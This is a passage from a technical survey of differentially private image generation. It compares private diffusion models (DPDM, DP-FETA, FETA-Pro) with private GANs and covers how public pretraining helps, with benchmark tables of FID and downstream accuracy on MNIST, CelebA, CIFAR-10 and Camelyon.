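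### Larger batches, averaged weights and a small network

Dockhorn and colleagues published no ablation for their other training choices. The case for these choices rests on reasoning and on earlier results with private classifiers.

They used batches of 4,096 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, they used 2,048, only because larger batches would not fit in memory. Increasing the batch size B raises the sampling rate, so σ_DP has to rise too, but for a fixed number of passes over the data it rises only with about the square root of B. After dividing by B, the noise in the average gradient falls as about 1/√B. Larger batches also mean fewer updates in the same number of passes, which limits how large B can usefully be.

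They also kept a running average of the weights, moving it 0.1% of the way towards the current weights after each update, and generated images with the averaged weights. The average covers roughly the last thousand updates, and because the privacy noise is independent between updates, much of it cancels. Averaging is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

The networks are tiny. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models have 1.75 million weights and the CelebA model 1.80 million, while the best non-private model for CIFAR-10 at the time had more than 100 million. They are small partly because storing a separate gradient for each image takes memory, and partly because every additional weight receives its own privacy noise, while clipping holds the gradient's norm to the same limit. Dockhorn and colleagues report, without giving figures, that smaller models did better throughout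 their experiments, the opposite of what others had found for private classifiers. The best size may be somewhat larger. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' MNIST model has 4.2 million weights and reached 98.6% accuracy, against 98.1% for the DPDM, although they also used more noised copies, different noise levels and another classifier.

### Sampling from an imperfect denoiser

Deterministic DDIM, the simplest sampler, adds no noise after the start, so the network's early mistakes stay in the image and later steps build on them. Stochastic DDIM removes about twice as much noise at each step, then adds fresh noise to return to the intended level. The fresh noise gradually obscures earlier mistakes.

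Deterministic and stochastic sampling would give the same distribution of images if the denoiser were perfect and the steps were small enough. Earlier work on non-private models found that the advantage of stochastic sampling shrinks as the denoiser improves. Dockhorn and colleagues therefore expected it to help private models a lot, because their denoisers are poor. They compared both versions of DDIM with Churn, a more elaborate stochastic sampler with adjustable settings. The table gives FID and downstream accuracy on MNIST.

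| Sampler | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic DDIM | 120 / 84.8% | 50.4 / 94.9% | 10.9 / 97.7% |
| Stochastic DDIM | 97.8 / 84.4% | 34.2 / 94.9% | 6.13 / 97.5% |
| Churn, tuned for FID | 61.9 / 71.9% | 23.4 / 93.4% | 5.01 / 97.3% |
| Churn, tuned for accuracy | 104 / 86.3% | 35.5 / 95.3% | 6.65 / 98.1% |

Stochastic DDIM has a clearly better FID than the deterministic sampler at every budget, and almost the same accuracy. Some of the FID gap may come from the number of steps, since the stochastic sampler took 1,000 and the deterministic one took 50. Accuracy probably changes so little because a classifier can learn the shape of a digit from an image with rough edges.

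Tuning Churn for FID lowers classifier accuracy, especially at ε = 0.2. There, the FID-tuned sampler raised the noise level by 20% before most steps, compared with 1% for the sampler tuned for accuracy. It also used much stronger guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's prediction with a class label and its prediction without one. Strong guidance produces cleaner, more typical digits but less variety. Dockhorn and colleagues think this loss of variety hurts the classifier. A classifier trained only on standard sevens will misread some of the slanted and crossed ones in the test set.

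FID also penalises missing variety, but when most images are badly flawed, making them cleaner presumably improves FID more than the lost variety worsens it. As the privacy budget grows, there are fewer flaws to repair and the conflict nearly disappears. The accuracy gap between the two Churn settings falls from 14.4 points at ε = 0.2 to 0.8 points at ε = 10.

Choosing a sampler can use private data too. For ε = 0.2, Dockhorn and colleagues tried 48 combinations of Churn settings and then 30 more, and chose the best by scores computed against real images. They say that their ε excludes the privacy loss from tuning, which they consider small.

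On MNIST at ε = 1, most of the improvement came from noise multiplicity, which averages over noise draws and lowered the FID from 76.9 to 34.8. Switching from v-prediction to EDM then lowered it to 34.2, and the tuned Churn sampler lowered it to 23.4.

### Where training from scratch still fails

Carlini and colleagues' attempts to train on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD had all diverged. Dockhorn and colleagues' model did train, and had an FID of 97.7 after 500 passes with K = 32 and ε = 10. Its samples have about the right colours and overall pixel statistics but no clear objects, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues could not recognise any of the ten classes in them.

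CIFAR-10 is harder because its images are more varied and there are fewer of them, not because of their size. The same network reached an FID of 21.1 on CelebA at the same 32 × 32 resolution and the same ε. CelebA has more than three times as many images, and all of them are faces in roughly the same position. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, and its subjects, such as trucks and frogs, appear at many angles and against many backgrounds.

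More data may help. The same network reached an FID of 61.3 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million varied photographs, with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 and only 100 passes at K = 8. Dockhorn and colleagues think this shows that the method scales well with the number of images, since a larger dataset needs less privacy noise for the same training. But FIDs on different datasets are hard to compare, and the ImageNet samples contain no clear objects either.

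### Learning from cheap summaries first

DP-SGD uses part of its privacy budget to teach the network very simple features, such as the outline of a shirt or the pink color of stained tissue. *From Easy to Hard* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DP-FETA, a method that teaches these features using less of that budget. It first trains the model on noisy averages of the private images, then runs DP-SGD on the images themselves.

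To make one average, which they call a central image, DP-FETA draws a random subset of expected size B_c from the private images, clips each image to length C_c as if it were a gradient, and computes

x̃ = (1/B_c) · ( Σᵢ clip(xᵢ) + σ_c · C_c · z )

This is the DP-SGD formula with images in place of gradients, and the same privacy accountant applies. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while the DPDM gradient has 1.75 million entries. With the same noise in each entry, the noise vector added to the image is about 47 times shorter than the one added to the gradient. The clipped vectors are equally long in both cases, so the average digit is still recognisable after the noise is added.

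Li and colleagues made 50 central images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 500 each for CelebA and Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. Each central image is made by averaging images of a single class. The model can then train on the central images for any number of ordinary updates, since post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. With so few images the model soon overfits, so the method keeps altering them with random combinations of 14 standard image transformations. This made the final FID 12.4% lower on average than using the central images unaltered.

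The summaries still use up budget, and DP-SGD has to make up for it with more noise. Li and colleagues measured the trade at ε = 1:

| Central images | σ_DP, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | σ_DP, CelebA | Accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 94.1% | 5.9 | 81.9% |
| 50 | 13.2 | 96.5% | 6.0 | 84.0% |
| 500 | 16.1 | 96.1% | 6.8 | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 24.4 | 95.1% | 8.1 | 81.4% |
| 1,250 | 40.0 | 93.3% | 9.2 | 81.2% |

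Warming up on 50 averages improves the model on MNIST, even though it raises the noise by 3%. With 1,250 averages, the noise triples and the model does worse than with no warm-up. The best number is about 500 for CelebA, which is larger and more varied.

Compared with DPDM at ε = 1, DP-FETA lowered the FID from 23.4 to 8.5 on MNIST, from 37.8 to 25.6 on Fashion-MNIST and from 77.1 to 41.5 on CelebA. On Camelyon, where a central image shows little more than the overall colour, the FID fell only from 57.1 to 52.8. On average, a model with the warm-up needed 18% of the DP-SGD updates to match the FID of a model without it, and the warm-up added about 1% to the training time.

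The gains in accuracy are less certain. Li and colleagues report that DP-FETA beat DPDM by 3.1 points on MNIST and 8.5 on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1. For these two datasets, they used the DPDM figures that Dockhorn and colleagues got with the sampler tuned for FID. Against the sampler tuned for accuracy, the lead shrinks to 1.2 and 2.7 points. However, DP-FETA gets good FID and good accuracy from the same set of images, which DPDM could not do at this privacy budget.

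An average only helps if the images resemble each other. The mean of 5,000 frogs in different positions is a greenish blur, and Li and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10. *From Easy to Hard++* describes a follow-up method, FETA-Pro, which adds a second, richer summary between the central images and DP-SGD, in the form of frequency features. Each pair of features is the cosine and sine of a randomly weighted sum of all the pixels in an image. Repeating this with m sets of weights and dividing every entry by √m gives a vector of 2m numbers whose length is exactly 1 for every image, so no clipping is needed and one image can change the average over N images by at most 1/N.

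These averages keep information that pixel averages lose. If half the images in a set are black (−1) and half are white (1), the average pixel is 0, the same as in a set of plain grey images. The average cosines differ, because a grey image's random sum is 0, which has a cosine of 1, while a black or white image's sum typically has a smaller cosine. With enough random sums, the average features describe how the images vary as well as what they have in common.

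A diffusion model can't easily learn from such a list, because the features describe clean images and the network's estimate of the clean image is blurry at most noise levels. FETA-Pro therefore trains a small auxiliary generator that makes an image in one step, and adjusts it until the average features of its images match the noisy private ones. The diffusion model trains first on the central images, then on the auxiliary generator's images, and finally on the private images with DP-SGD. Training the diffusion model on the features directly, without the auxiliary generator, raised the MNIST FID at ε = 1 from 8.0 to 36.5. The order of training also matters. On Camelyon, the FID was 37.7 when the model learned the frequency features before the central images, and 31.0 when it learned them after.

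*From Easy to Hard++* compares the three methods in one codebase, with diffusion networks of 3.8 million weights. Each cell gives FID and downstream accuracy.

| Dataset | ε | DPDM | DP-FETA | FETA-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 36.1 / 89.2% | 13.7 / 95.6% | 8.0 / 97.3% |
| CelebA | 1 | 153.9 / 74.5% | 60.2 / 82.3% | 48.0 / 90.0% |
| Camelyon | 1 | 111.9 / 80.6% | 52.8 / 77.3% | 31.0 / 84.0% |
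| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 206.4 / 28.9% | 139.8 / 35.1% | 120.4 / 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 110.1 / 36.8% | 95.3 / 43.3% | 69.0 / 47.0% |

The FID ranking is the same in every row, though DPDM has a higher accuracy than DP-FETA on Camelyon. The older methods mostly have worse FIDs in the table than in their own papers. Dockhorn and colleagues reported an FID of 71.8 for CelebA at ε = 1, less than half the table's figure, although their model ignored labels and had a different size. Li and colleagues reported FIDs for DP-FETA of 8.5 on MNIST, about the same as FETA-Pro's, and 41.5 on CelebA, which is better than FETA-Pro's. *From Easy to Hard++* gives DPDM's FID on Fashion-MNIST as 28.8 in one place and 53.5 in another. In both papers, some warm-up is much better than none. How much the frequency features add is less clear, except on Camelyon, where DP-FETA has the same FID in both papers and FETA-Pro's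 is clearly better.

With FETA-Pro, accuracy also depends on how much of the privacy budget goes to each kind of summary, and ranged from 90.7% to 97.3% on MNIST at ε = 1. The best splits gave the least to the central images, more to the frequency features and the most to DP-SGD.

On CIFAR-10, the warm-up lowers the FID at ε = 10 from 110.1 to 69.0. Ho and colleagues' non-private model reached 3.17 in 2020. A classifier trained on FETA-Pro's images labels fewer than half of the real test images correctly, compared with one in ten for random guessing.

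## Do private diffusion models beat private GANs, and why?

Private diffusion models produce better images than private GANs at ε = 10. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds of model with networks of similar size, and the diffusion model had the lower FID on all seven private datasets. Downstream accuracy is closer, and at ε = 1 the two were nearly level on average, with the GAN ahead on three datasets. The very wide gaps in earlier papers came mostly from GANs with one badly chosen setting.

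### Making a GAN private

A GAN's generator, Gen, turns a list of random numbers z into an image in a single pass. Its discriminator, Dis, takes an image and outputs the probability that the image is real. The two networks train against each other on

min over Gen, max over Dis: E[log Dis(x)] + E[log(1 − Dis(Gen(z)))]

where x is a training image. The discriminator raises this quantity by giving high probabilities to real images and low ones to generated images. The generator lowers it by producing images that get high probabilities.

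Only the discriminator receives training images, so the usual private GAN, or DP-GAN, applies DP-SGD to the discriminator alone. Each update uses a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and DP-SGD clips the gradient for every image in both. The generator then trains on gradients computed through the discriminator, with no clipping or added noise. These gradients depend on the private images only through the discriminator's weights, which are already differentially private, so the generator has the same guarantee by post-processing. The privacy accountant therefore counts only discriminator updates.

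DP-CGAN is a differentially private GAN that generates images of a chosen class. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021), it splits the discriminator's loss between real and generated images and clips the gradients of each part separately.

GS-WGAN puts the noise somewhere else. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient is a product of two factors:

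(change in loss per change in the generated image) × (change in the image per change in the generator's weights)

Only the first factor depends on the discriminator, and therefore on private data. GS-WGAN clips this factor and adds noise to it. The discriminators train without noise on separate portions of the data, and the owner never publishes them. The owner can train them on the private images for as long as needed before the generator starts training, without using any of the privacy budget, but every generator update uses some of it.

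This approach is attractive because it adds noise to fewer values. The first factor has one entry per pixel, or 784 for each generated MNIST digit, while a small discriminator has well over a million weights. On MNIST at ε = 10, the published FID was 61.3 for GS-WGAN and 179.2 for DP-CGAN. Results like these suggested that DP-SGD on the discriminator was a poor way to train a GAN, and several groups developed alternatives.

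### Mode collapse and a neglected setting

GANs can suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces a few images over and over instead of the full variety in the data. The generator's loss scores each image separately, so it doesn't directly reward variety. If the discriminator rates one particular image of a 6 as probably real, the generator can keep its loss low by producing that image every time, until the discriminator learns to reject it. Ordinary training depends on the discriminator learning this quickly. "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

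DP-SGD makes the problem worse because it slows down only one of the two networks, the discriminator. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, measured how accurately the discriminator told real digits from generated ones just before each generator update. Without privacy, its accuracy settled at about 60%. With DP-SGD and one discriminator update per generator update, accuracy dropped to 50% at the very start, no better than guessing, and never recovered, so the generator got almost no information from the discriminator's feedback.

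In a run with ten discriminator updates per generator update, the generator also collapsed as training continued. The digits were varied after 50,000 discriminator updates, when the run had used about ε = 2.85. By 150,000 updates, the run had used more of its privacy budget, but many of the 6s and 7s were slight variations of the same image, and both FID and accuracy were worse.

To fix this, they updated the discriminator more often between generator updates. This uses no extra privacy budget, because the total number of discriminator updates stays the same (450,000 at ε = 10) and the generator gets fewer. On MNIST at ε = 10, raising the number of discriminator updates per generator update from 1 to 50 lowered FID from 205.3 to 18.5. Raising it to 200 was too much, because the budget ran out before the generator had been updated enough.

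Lowering the noise should also help the discriminator, so Bie and colleagues tested that. They kept the ratio at 1 and tried a range of noise multipliers, shortening each run to stay at ε = 10. The best FID was 127.1. At the lowest noise they tried, σ_DP = 0.4, the budget allowed only 360 discriminator updates.

In another experiment, a GAN was trained without privacy, saved at three points, and then trained further from each point with DP-SGD. With few discriminator steps per generator step, the discriminator's accuracy fell below the non-private level and the images deteriorated. With 50 discriminator steps per generator step, the accuracy followed the non-private run and the images kept improving. These generators started out well, so a weak start can't be the whole problem.

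The same idea also led to a larger batch, of up to 2,048 images instead of 128, and to a ratio that starts at 1 and rises whenever the discriminator's accuracy on generated images drops below a threshold of 60% or 70%. Checking accuracy only on generated images uses no additional privacy budget, by the post-processing property, while checking it on real images would use some. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs on MNIST at ε = 10, with each row adding to the one above.

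| Change | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator update per generator update | 205.3 ± 0.9 | 40.3 ± 6.3% |
| 50 discriminator updates | 18.5 ± 0.9 | 93.0 ± 0.6% |
| Larger batches, ratio tuned again | 13.2 ± 1.1 | 94.0 ± 0.6% |
| Ratio adjusted during training | 12.8 ± 0.3 | 95.1 ± 0.1% |

The GAN in the second row already beats GS-WGAN and every other private GAN in the comparison. None of these changes improves GANs in general. Without privacy, using ten discriminator updates instead of one raised the FID from 3.4 to 8.3, and larger batches made almost no difference.

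Dockhorn and colleagues compared DPDM with an earlier version of this GAN, which had an FID of 13.0. These are their figures at ε = 10, with DPDM's sampler tuned for FID:

| Method | MNIST FID | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 5.01 | 97.3% | 18.6 | 84.9% |
| Retuned GAN | 13.0 | 95.0% | 56.8 | 74.8% |
| GS-WGAN | 61.3 | 80% | 131.3 | 65% |
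| DP-CGAN | 179.2 | 63% | 243.8 | 46% |

Retuning a private GAN closes about 95% of the FID gap between DP-CGAN and DPDM on MNIST and 83% on Fashion-MNIST. The retuned GAN also uses a different network from DP-CGAN, but FID fell from 205.3 to 18.5 within one network, so tuning accounts for most of the improvement.

DPDM still beats the retuned GAN, as Bie and colleagues acknowledge. Its lead is larger at ε = 1, where the GAN had an MNIST FID of 56.2 and an accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 23.4 and 93.4% for DPDM. The GAN scores come from other papers, which used different classifiers and FID code, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 13-point gap in accuracy.

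Part of the remaining gap has nothing to do with privacy. Trained without privacy, Bie and colleagues' GAN reached an FID of 16.5 and an accuracy of 79.5% on Fashion-MNIST. DPDM at ε = 10 had nearly the same FID and an accuracy more than five points higher. So even if DP-SGD had not harmed this GAN, roughly half of the ten-point accuracy difference in the table would remain. A stronger GAN might do better, with or without privacy.

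### Three arguments for diffusion

Dockhorn and colleagues gave three reasons to expect diffusion models to work better with DP-SGD than GANs do, but offered much more evidence for some than for others.

One reason private diffusion models beat private GANs is the loss they train on. A diffusion model learns by regression to predict the clean image, which stays the same throughout training. If privacy noise pushes the weights the wrong way in one update, later updates pull them back towards the same target. In a GAN, the generator and discriminator learn from each other, so an error in the discriminator misdirects the generator, which changes the images the discriminator learns from next.

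This argument is plausible, but Dockhorn and colleagues did not test it experimentally. The best support comes from work on GANs, in which Bie and colleagues saw the discriminator's accuracy fall to chance and the generator collapse. Their retuned GAN, though, shows that much of this is avoidable.

A simple loss is not enough by itself to beat private GANs. The VE recipe uses the same kind of regression loss as the other diffusion recipes, but at ε = 10 it had an MNIST FID of 88.6 and an accuracy of 63.8%, worse than GS-WGAN on both measures and about level with DP-CGAN on accuracy.

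A GAN's generator must produce a finished image in one pass, while a diffusion model's network only has to learn a single denoising step. Dockhorn and colleagues argue that this makes the denoiser a simpler and smoother function, which should be easier to learn in the limited number of updates a privacy budget allows.

They measured smoothness on a toy problem. The data were points in a plane, in nine tight clusters at least 12.5 standard deviations apart. They trained a diffusion model with 267,000 weights and a GAN whose generator had 264,000, both without privacy. For a function F that maps points in the plane to points in the plane, the Jacobian is a 2 × 2 table of slopes, which give the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. Their measure of complexity was the average of the four squared slopes added together:

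J = E[ ‖∂F/∂x‖² ]

The generator has to split a single round cloud of random points into nine separate clusters. Two nearby inputs on either side of a boundary between clusters must end up far apart, so the slopes there are steep. A denoiser's task is easier when the noise is very high or very low. At very high noise, its output is close to the centre of the dataset whatever the input, so the slopes are nearly zero. At very low noise, it returns the input almost unchanged, so the slopes are about 1.

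The measurement was consistent with this reasoning. The denoiser was much less complex than the GAN's generator, and also less complex than the diffusion model's full 100-step sampling process, treated as one function. Diffusion therefore lets a simple network carry out generation, though it doesn't make generation as a whole simpler.

The experiment used two-dimensional points instead of images and did not use DP-SGD, so it can't show that a smoother function is easier to learn from clipped and noisy gradients. The two models also fitted the data differently. The GAN placed 56.8% of its points within one standard deviation of a cluster centre, compared with 39.4% in the data and 37.2% for the diffusion model.

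The third argument is that diffusion sampling can correct errors. A stochastic sampler can obscure early mistakes with fresh noise, while a GAN has no later step to repair them. Dockhorn and colleagues demonstrated this effect on privately trained models by comparing stochastic and deterministic DDIM.

By a rough estimate, the stochastic sampler accounts for most of DPDM's FID lead over the retuned GAN on MNIST, but little of it on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST at ε = 10, DPDM's FID is 10.9 with deterministic sampling and 6.13 with stochastic DDIM, compared with 13.0 for the GAN, though the stochastic sampler's gain includes any benefit from its larger number of steps. On Fashion-MNIST, DPDM's FID is 19.7 with the deterministic sampler and 17.4 with the stochastic one, compared with 56.8 for the GAN. Classifier accuracy is practically the same with either sampler on both datasets, so error correction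 can't explain why classifiers learn more from DPDM's images.

### A comparison with matched networks

Scores from different papers reflect differences in network size, training length and classifier as well as method. Gong and colleagues built their benchmark to separate these effects. It covers twelve private methods, seven datasets treated as private, and two public datasets for pretraining. For the main comparison, they reduced larger images to 32 × 32, generated 60,000 images per dataset, and computed seven measures, including FID and downstream accuracy.

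Gong and colleagues also changed how the classifier is chosen. Training a classifier on generated images produces many intermediate versions, and several earlier papers had reported whichever version did best on the real test images. Gong and colleagues instead used a separate set of real images to choose the version, and added noise to the number of correct answers to keep the choice private. They used the test set only for the final score.

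The main comparison is between DPDM, a diffusion model, and a DP-GAN based on BigGAN that applies DP-SGD to its discriminator. DPDM and the GAN's generator each have 3.8 million weights, and the discriminator has 1.6 million. DPDM uses 32 noised copies per image. Both models used batches of 4,096 and the same number of private updates, 2,196 on MNIST. Neither was pretrained on public data, a step that helps diffusion models more than GANs.

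| Dataset | Accuracy at ε = 1, GAN / DPDM | Accuracy at ε = 10, GAN / DPDM | FID at ε = 10, GAN / DPDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.4 / 89.2% | 92.7 / 97.7% | 30.3 / 4.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.8 / 76.4% | 70.3 / 85.6% | 76.9 / 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.2 / 28.9% | 30.5 / 36.8% | 138.7 / 110.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 / 2.4% | 1.7 / 6.4% | 181.0 / 130.2 |
| EuroSAT | 39.4 / 48.8% | 38.2 / 72.8% | 222.4 / 168.8 |
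| CelebA | 77.9 / 74.5% | 89.2 / 91.8% | 31.7 / 28.8 |
| Camelyon | 83.2 / 80.6% | 79.6 / 79.5% | 66.9 / 29.2 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and EuroSAT consists of satellite images of land. On CelebA, the classifier labels each face as male or female.

At ε = 10, DPDM leads on everything except Camelyon accuracy, where the difference is a tenth of a point. At ε = 1, the averages over the seven datasets are 56.1% for the GAN and 57.3% for DPDM. Raising ε to 10 adds ten points to DPDM's average and only about one to the GAN's.

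Mode collapse lowers recall, the share of real images that have a generated image close to them. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to a real one. On CelebA at ε = 10, the GAN and DPDM had almost the same precision, 0.62 and 0.60, but the GAN's recall was 0.05 and DPDM's was 0.15. On Fashion-MNIST, the GAN's recall was 0.02 and DPDM's was 0.38. DPDM had higher recall on six datasets, and on CIFAR-100 both were close to zero. We would expect low recall if the GAN keeps producing similar images, but a generator that produces poor images will also have low recall.

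The GAN also lost more accuracy than DPDM on larger images. When the CelebA images went from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels, the GAN's accuracy at ε = 10 fell from 89.2% to 61.8%, about what a classifier gets by always guessing the more common sex. DPDM's fell from 91.8% to 78.7%.

### Why the GAN keeps up at ε = 1

One possible reason is that DP-SGD adds noise to fewer weights in the GAN. The discriminator's 1.6 million weights receive noise, but the generator's 3.8 million receive none directly, while in DPDM all 3.8 million weights receive it. With the same batch size, number of updates and privacy budget, σ_DP is the same for both, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. DPDM's noise is therefore about 1.5 times as long relative to the clipping norm. This matters most when σ_DP is large, so it would favour the GAN at ε = 1 and have little effect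 at ε = 10.

This explanation is an inference, and no one seems to have tested it directly. An obvious test would be to train a diffusion model with 1.6 million weights under the same settings. GS-WGAN's results cast some doubt on the explanation, because it adds noise to far fewer values than either model but still had worse FID and accuracy than the benchmark's other GAN on all seven datasets at ε = 10. But those results may have another cause, since the benchmark divided the training data among 1,000 discriminators, leaving each with only 55 of the 55,000 MNIST images.

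The benchmark's DPDM may also be weaker than it could be. It reached 89.2% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1, compared with 92.4% for the GAN. Dockhorn and colleagues' original DPDM would beat that GAN result with either of its tuned samplers. The benchmark's network is more than twice the size of the original and trained for about half as many updates. Different classifiers could also explain some of the difference between the two DPDMs.

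The comparison also depends on how the GAN is trained. On MNIST at ε = 10, Bie and colleagues' GAN scored 95.1%, against 92.7% for the benchmark's GAN, but at ε = 1 it scored only 81.3%, against 92.4%. The settings that Gong and colleagues list for their GAN do not include the number of discriminator updates per generator update, which made the greatest difference in Bie and colleagues' experiments. If that ratio was poorly chosen, it could explain why the benchmark's GAN gained so little from a larger privacy budget, since a larger budget reduces the noise but doesn't correct an imbalance between the two networks.

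The CelebA and Camelyon tasks have only two classes each, and a classifier can probably separate them fairly well without seeing much variety. Bie and colleagues' CelebA result is consistent with this. Their GAN's accuracy at ε = 10 was 82.4%, the best then reported, although its FID was 170.8, about eight times that of DPDM trained without labels.

Chance could also account for some of the GAN's lead. It leads by 2.6 to 3.4 points on the three datasets at ε = 1, but Gong and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. Accuracy across Bie and colleagues' three CelebA runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

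### Is private GAN training really less stable?

The usual complaint about GANs is that they are unstable, so it would help to train both kinds of model several times with different random seeds under the same budget. Neither Dockhorn and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report how much their diffusion models' results vary across seeds. The evidence on seeds comes almost entirely from Bie and colleagues and covers only GANs.

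In their results, stability depends on the dataset, the privacy budget and the tuning. On MNIST at ε = 10, the final method varied very little, with an FID of 12.8 ± 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST its FID was 62.3 ± 8.7, compared with 16.5 ± 1.7 without privacy, and on CelebA it was 170.8 ± 20.3, compared with 30.0 ± 1.6. As a share of the FID, the spread increased less than the raw figures suggest, from 10% without privacy to 14% with it on Fashion-MNIST and from 5% to 12% on CelebA.

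The worst case was ε = 1 on MNIST. With large batches and a fixed ratio of discriminator to generator updates, the FID was 106.2 ± 64.0, so some runs were close to useless and others fairly good. Adjusting the ratio during training reduced the FID to 52.6 ± 3.2. A hospital that reran training until it got a good result would use more of its privacy budget, so a spread of 64 would be a serious problem.

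Both kinds of model are sensitive to their settings. The GAN's best ratio on MNIST was 50 with batches of 128 images and 5 with batches of 2,048, and on Fashion-MNIST it was about 100 with the smaller batches. Dockhorn and colleagues used the same recipe, learning rate and clipping norm for DPDM on three datasets at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, and they describe it as very robust, but switching to the VE recipe made it worse than GS-WGAN on MNIST. DPDM's good settings seem to carry over better across datasets, which is useful when every trial run uses private data, but bad settings hurt it just as much.

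At least one direct comparison favours the GAN. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) used DP-SGD to train a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder on a small amount of MNIST data. The GAN held up best on every measure of image quality. The diffusion model's structural similarity score, which compares local patterns in images, fell from 0.53 to 0.36. The preferred noise setting for all three models was 0.15, partly because an empirical estimate of leakage was close to zero there. If that setting is a noise multiplier in the usual sense, it is about a sixteenth of what DPDM used at ε = 10, and the formal guarantee would be very weak. The result is therefore more relevant to training on small datasets than to training under strict privacy.

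GANs may also be more resistant to attack. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the two families using membership inference and argues that GANs have an advantage because the generator has no direct contact with the training images. Two models with the same (ε, δ) have the same limit on what any attacker can learn, but one can leak less than the other in practice. Choosing DPDM for its better images might therefore mean somewhat more leakage.

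## How much does pretraining on public images help?

On CIFAR-10, public pretraining makes private image generators usable. Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion model, trained from scratch at ε = 10, had an FID of 97.7 and produced no recognisable objects. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained a model on ImageNet without differential privacy, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at the same ε, reaching an FID of 9.8. The benefit is much smaller on some other datasets. The approach also depends on treating ImageNet's photographs as public, which not everyone accepts.

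### Why a public start helps

Pretraining on public images uses no privacy budget, because the pretrained weights are the same whether or not a particular image is in the private dataset, so privacy accounting starts at the first private update. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained their model on ImageNet32, a copy of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, for 200,000 ordinary updates of 1,024 images each.

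After pretraining, the network can already clean up edges and textures and produce something like a photograph. DP-SGD only has to adapt it to the new dataset. This took 200 private updates, compared with 4,000 for the much smaller MNIST model that the same team trained from scratch. At the same privacy budget and batch size, 4,000 updates would have needed roughly 4.5 times as much noise as 200.

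They also used batches of 16,384 images, about a third of CIFAR-10. By the Rényi formula, 200 such updates at ε = 10 require a σ_DP of about 3, close to the 2.852 used in the MNIST run. But the batch is four times as large, so the noise in each entry of the average gradient is about a quarter as large relative to the clipping norm.

### Results on photographs and tissue

The tuned model has 80.4 million weights, about 45 times as many as Dockhorn and colleagues' largest. The best earlier method with ImageNet pretraining had an FID of 26.8 on CIFAR-10. It uses a public network to turn the private images into features, adds noise to the average features, and trains a generator to match these noisy averages. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues got a better FID at ε = 1 than this method did at ε = 10.

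A classifier trained on 50,000 generated images labelled 72.9% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Generating more images doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and with a million of them accuracy rose to 86.0%. An ensemble of five classifiers reached 88.0%. Pretraining the classifier on ImageNet32 helped about as much as the extra images, raising accuracy to 86.6% with only 50,000 generated images, and adding more then made little difference. On MNIST, extra images didn't help.

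Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compare their 88.0% with 51.0% for the earlier method. Their 72.9% result is probably a fairer comparison, because it comes from a single classifier without pretraining, trained on as many generated images as there are real ones. It is still about 22 points above the earlier method, but a classifier that De and colleagues trained directly on the real images with DP-SGD reached 96.6%.

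A model pretrained on ImageNet might keep producing ImageNet images after fine-tuning. To check this, the team trained a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 images from ImageNet32 images. The classifier was 98.0% accurate, and it labeled 92% of the generated images as CIFAR-10.

They also tested whether an outside party could use the generated images to choose a classifier. They trained three kinds of network with various learning rates and weight decays, and compared how the networks ranked on generated and real data. The generated data were good enough for finding the best or second-best settings overall, but unreliable for ranking settings within one kind of network. The team recommends using the generated data only as a rough guide.

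Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue patches labelled by whether the centre shows tumour cells, is further from ImageNet, which consists mostly of everyday objects and animals. The 302,436 training patches come from three hospitals and the test patches from another, where the staining looks different. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues shrank the patches to 32 × 32 pixels and again made 200 updates with 16,384 images each, so each patch was drawn about 11 times on average.

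A classifier pretrained on ImageNet32 and then tuned on the generated patches reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for the best non-private classifier trained on real patches and 90.5% for the team's own DP-SGD classifier. Because of that pretraining, the 91.1% is not due to the generated patches alone. The team did not train a Camelyon17 generator from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much pretraining the generator helped.

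### Concentrating on the middle noise levels

A pretrained network needs more fine-tuning at some noise levels than at others. At low noise, it has to remove faint noise from the picture, and a network that can do this for ImageNet can mostly do it for other images. At high noise, almost nothing of the picture is visible, and the network only has to move towards something that looks natural. At medium noise, it has to infer what the picture contains, which depends on the dataset. Membership inference attacks also succeed most often at medium noise, which suggests that the model's output depends most on its particular training images at that level.

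Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore drew the timesteps unevenly during private tuning. The values of σ below come from their noise schedule.

| Timesteps | Approximate σ | Share if uniform | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | below 0.1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 30–600 | 0.1 to 6 | 57% | 78.5% |
| 600–1,000 | above 6 | 40% | 20% |

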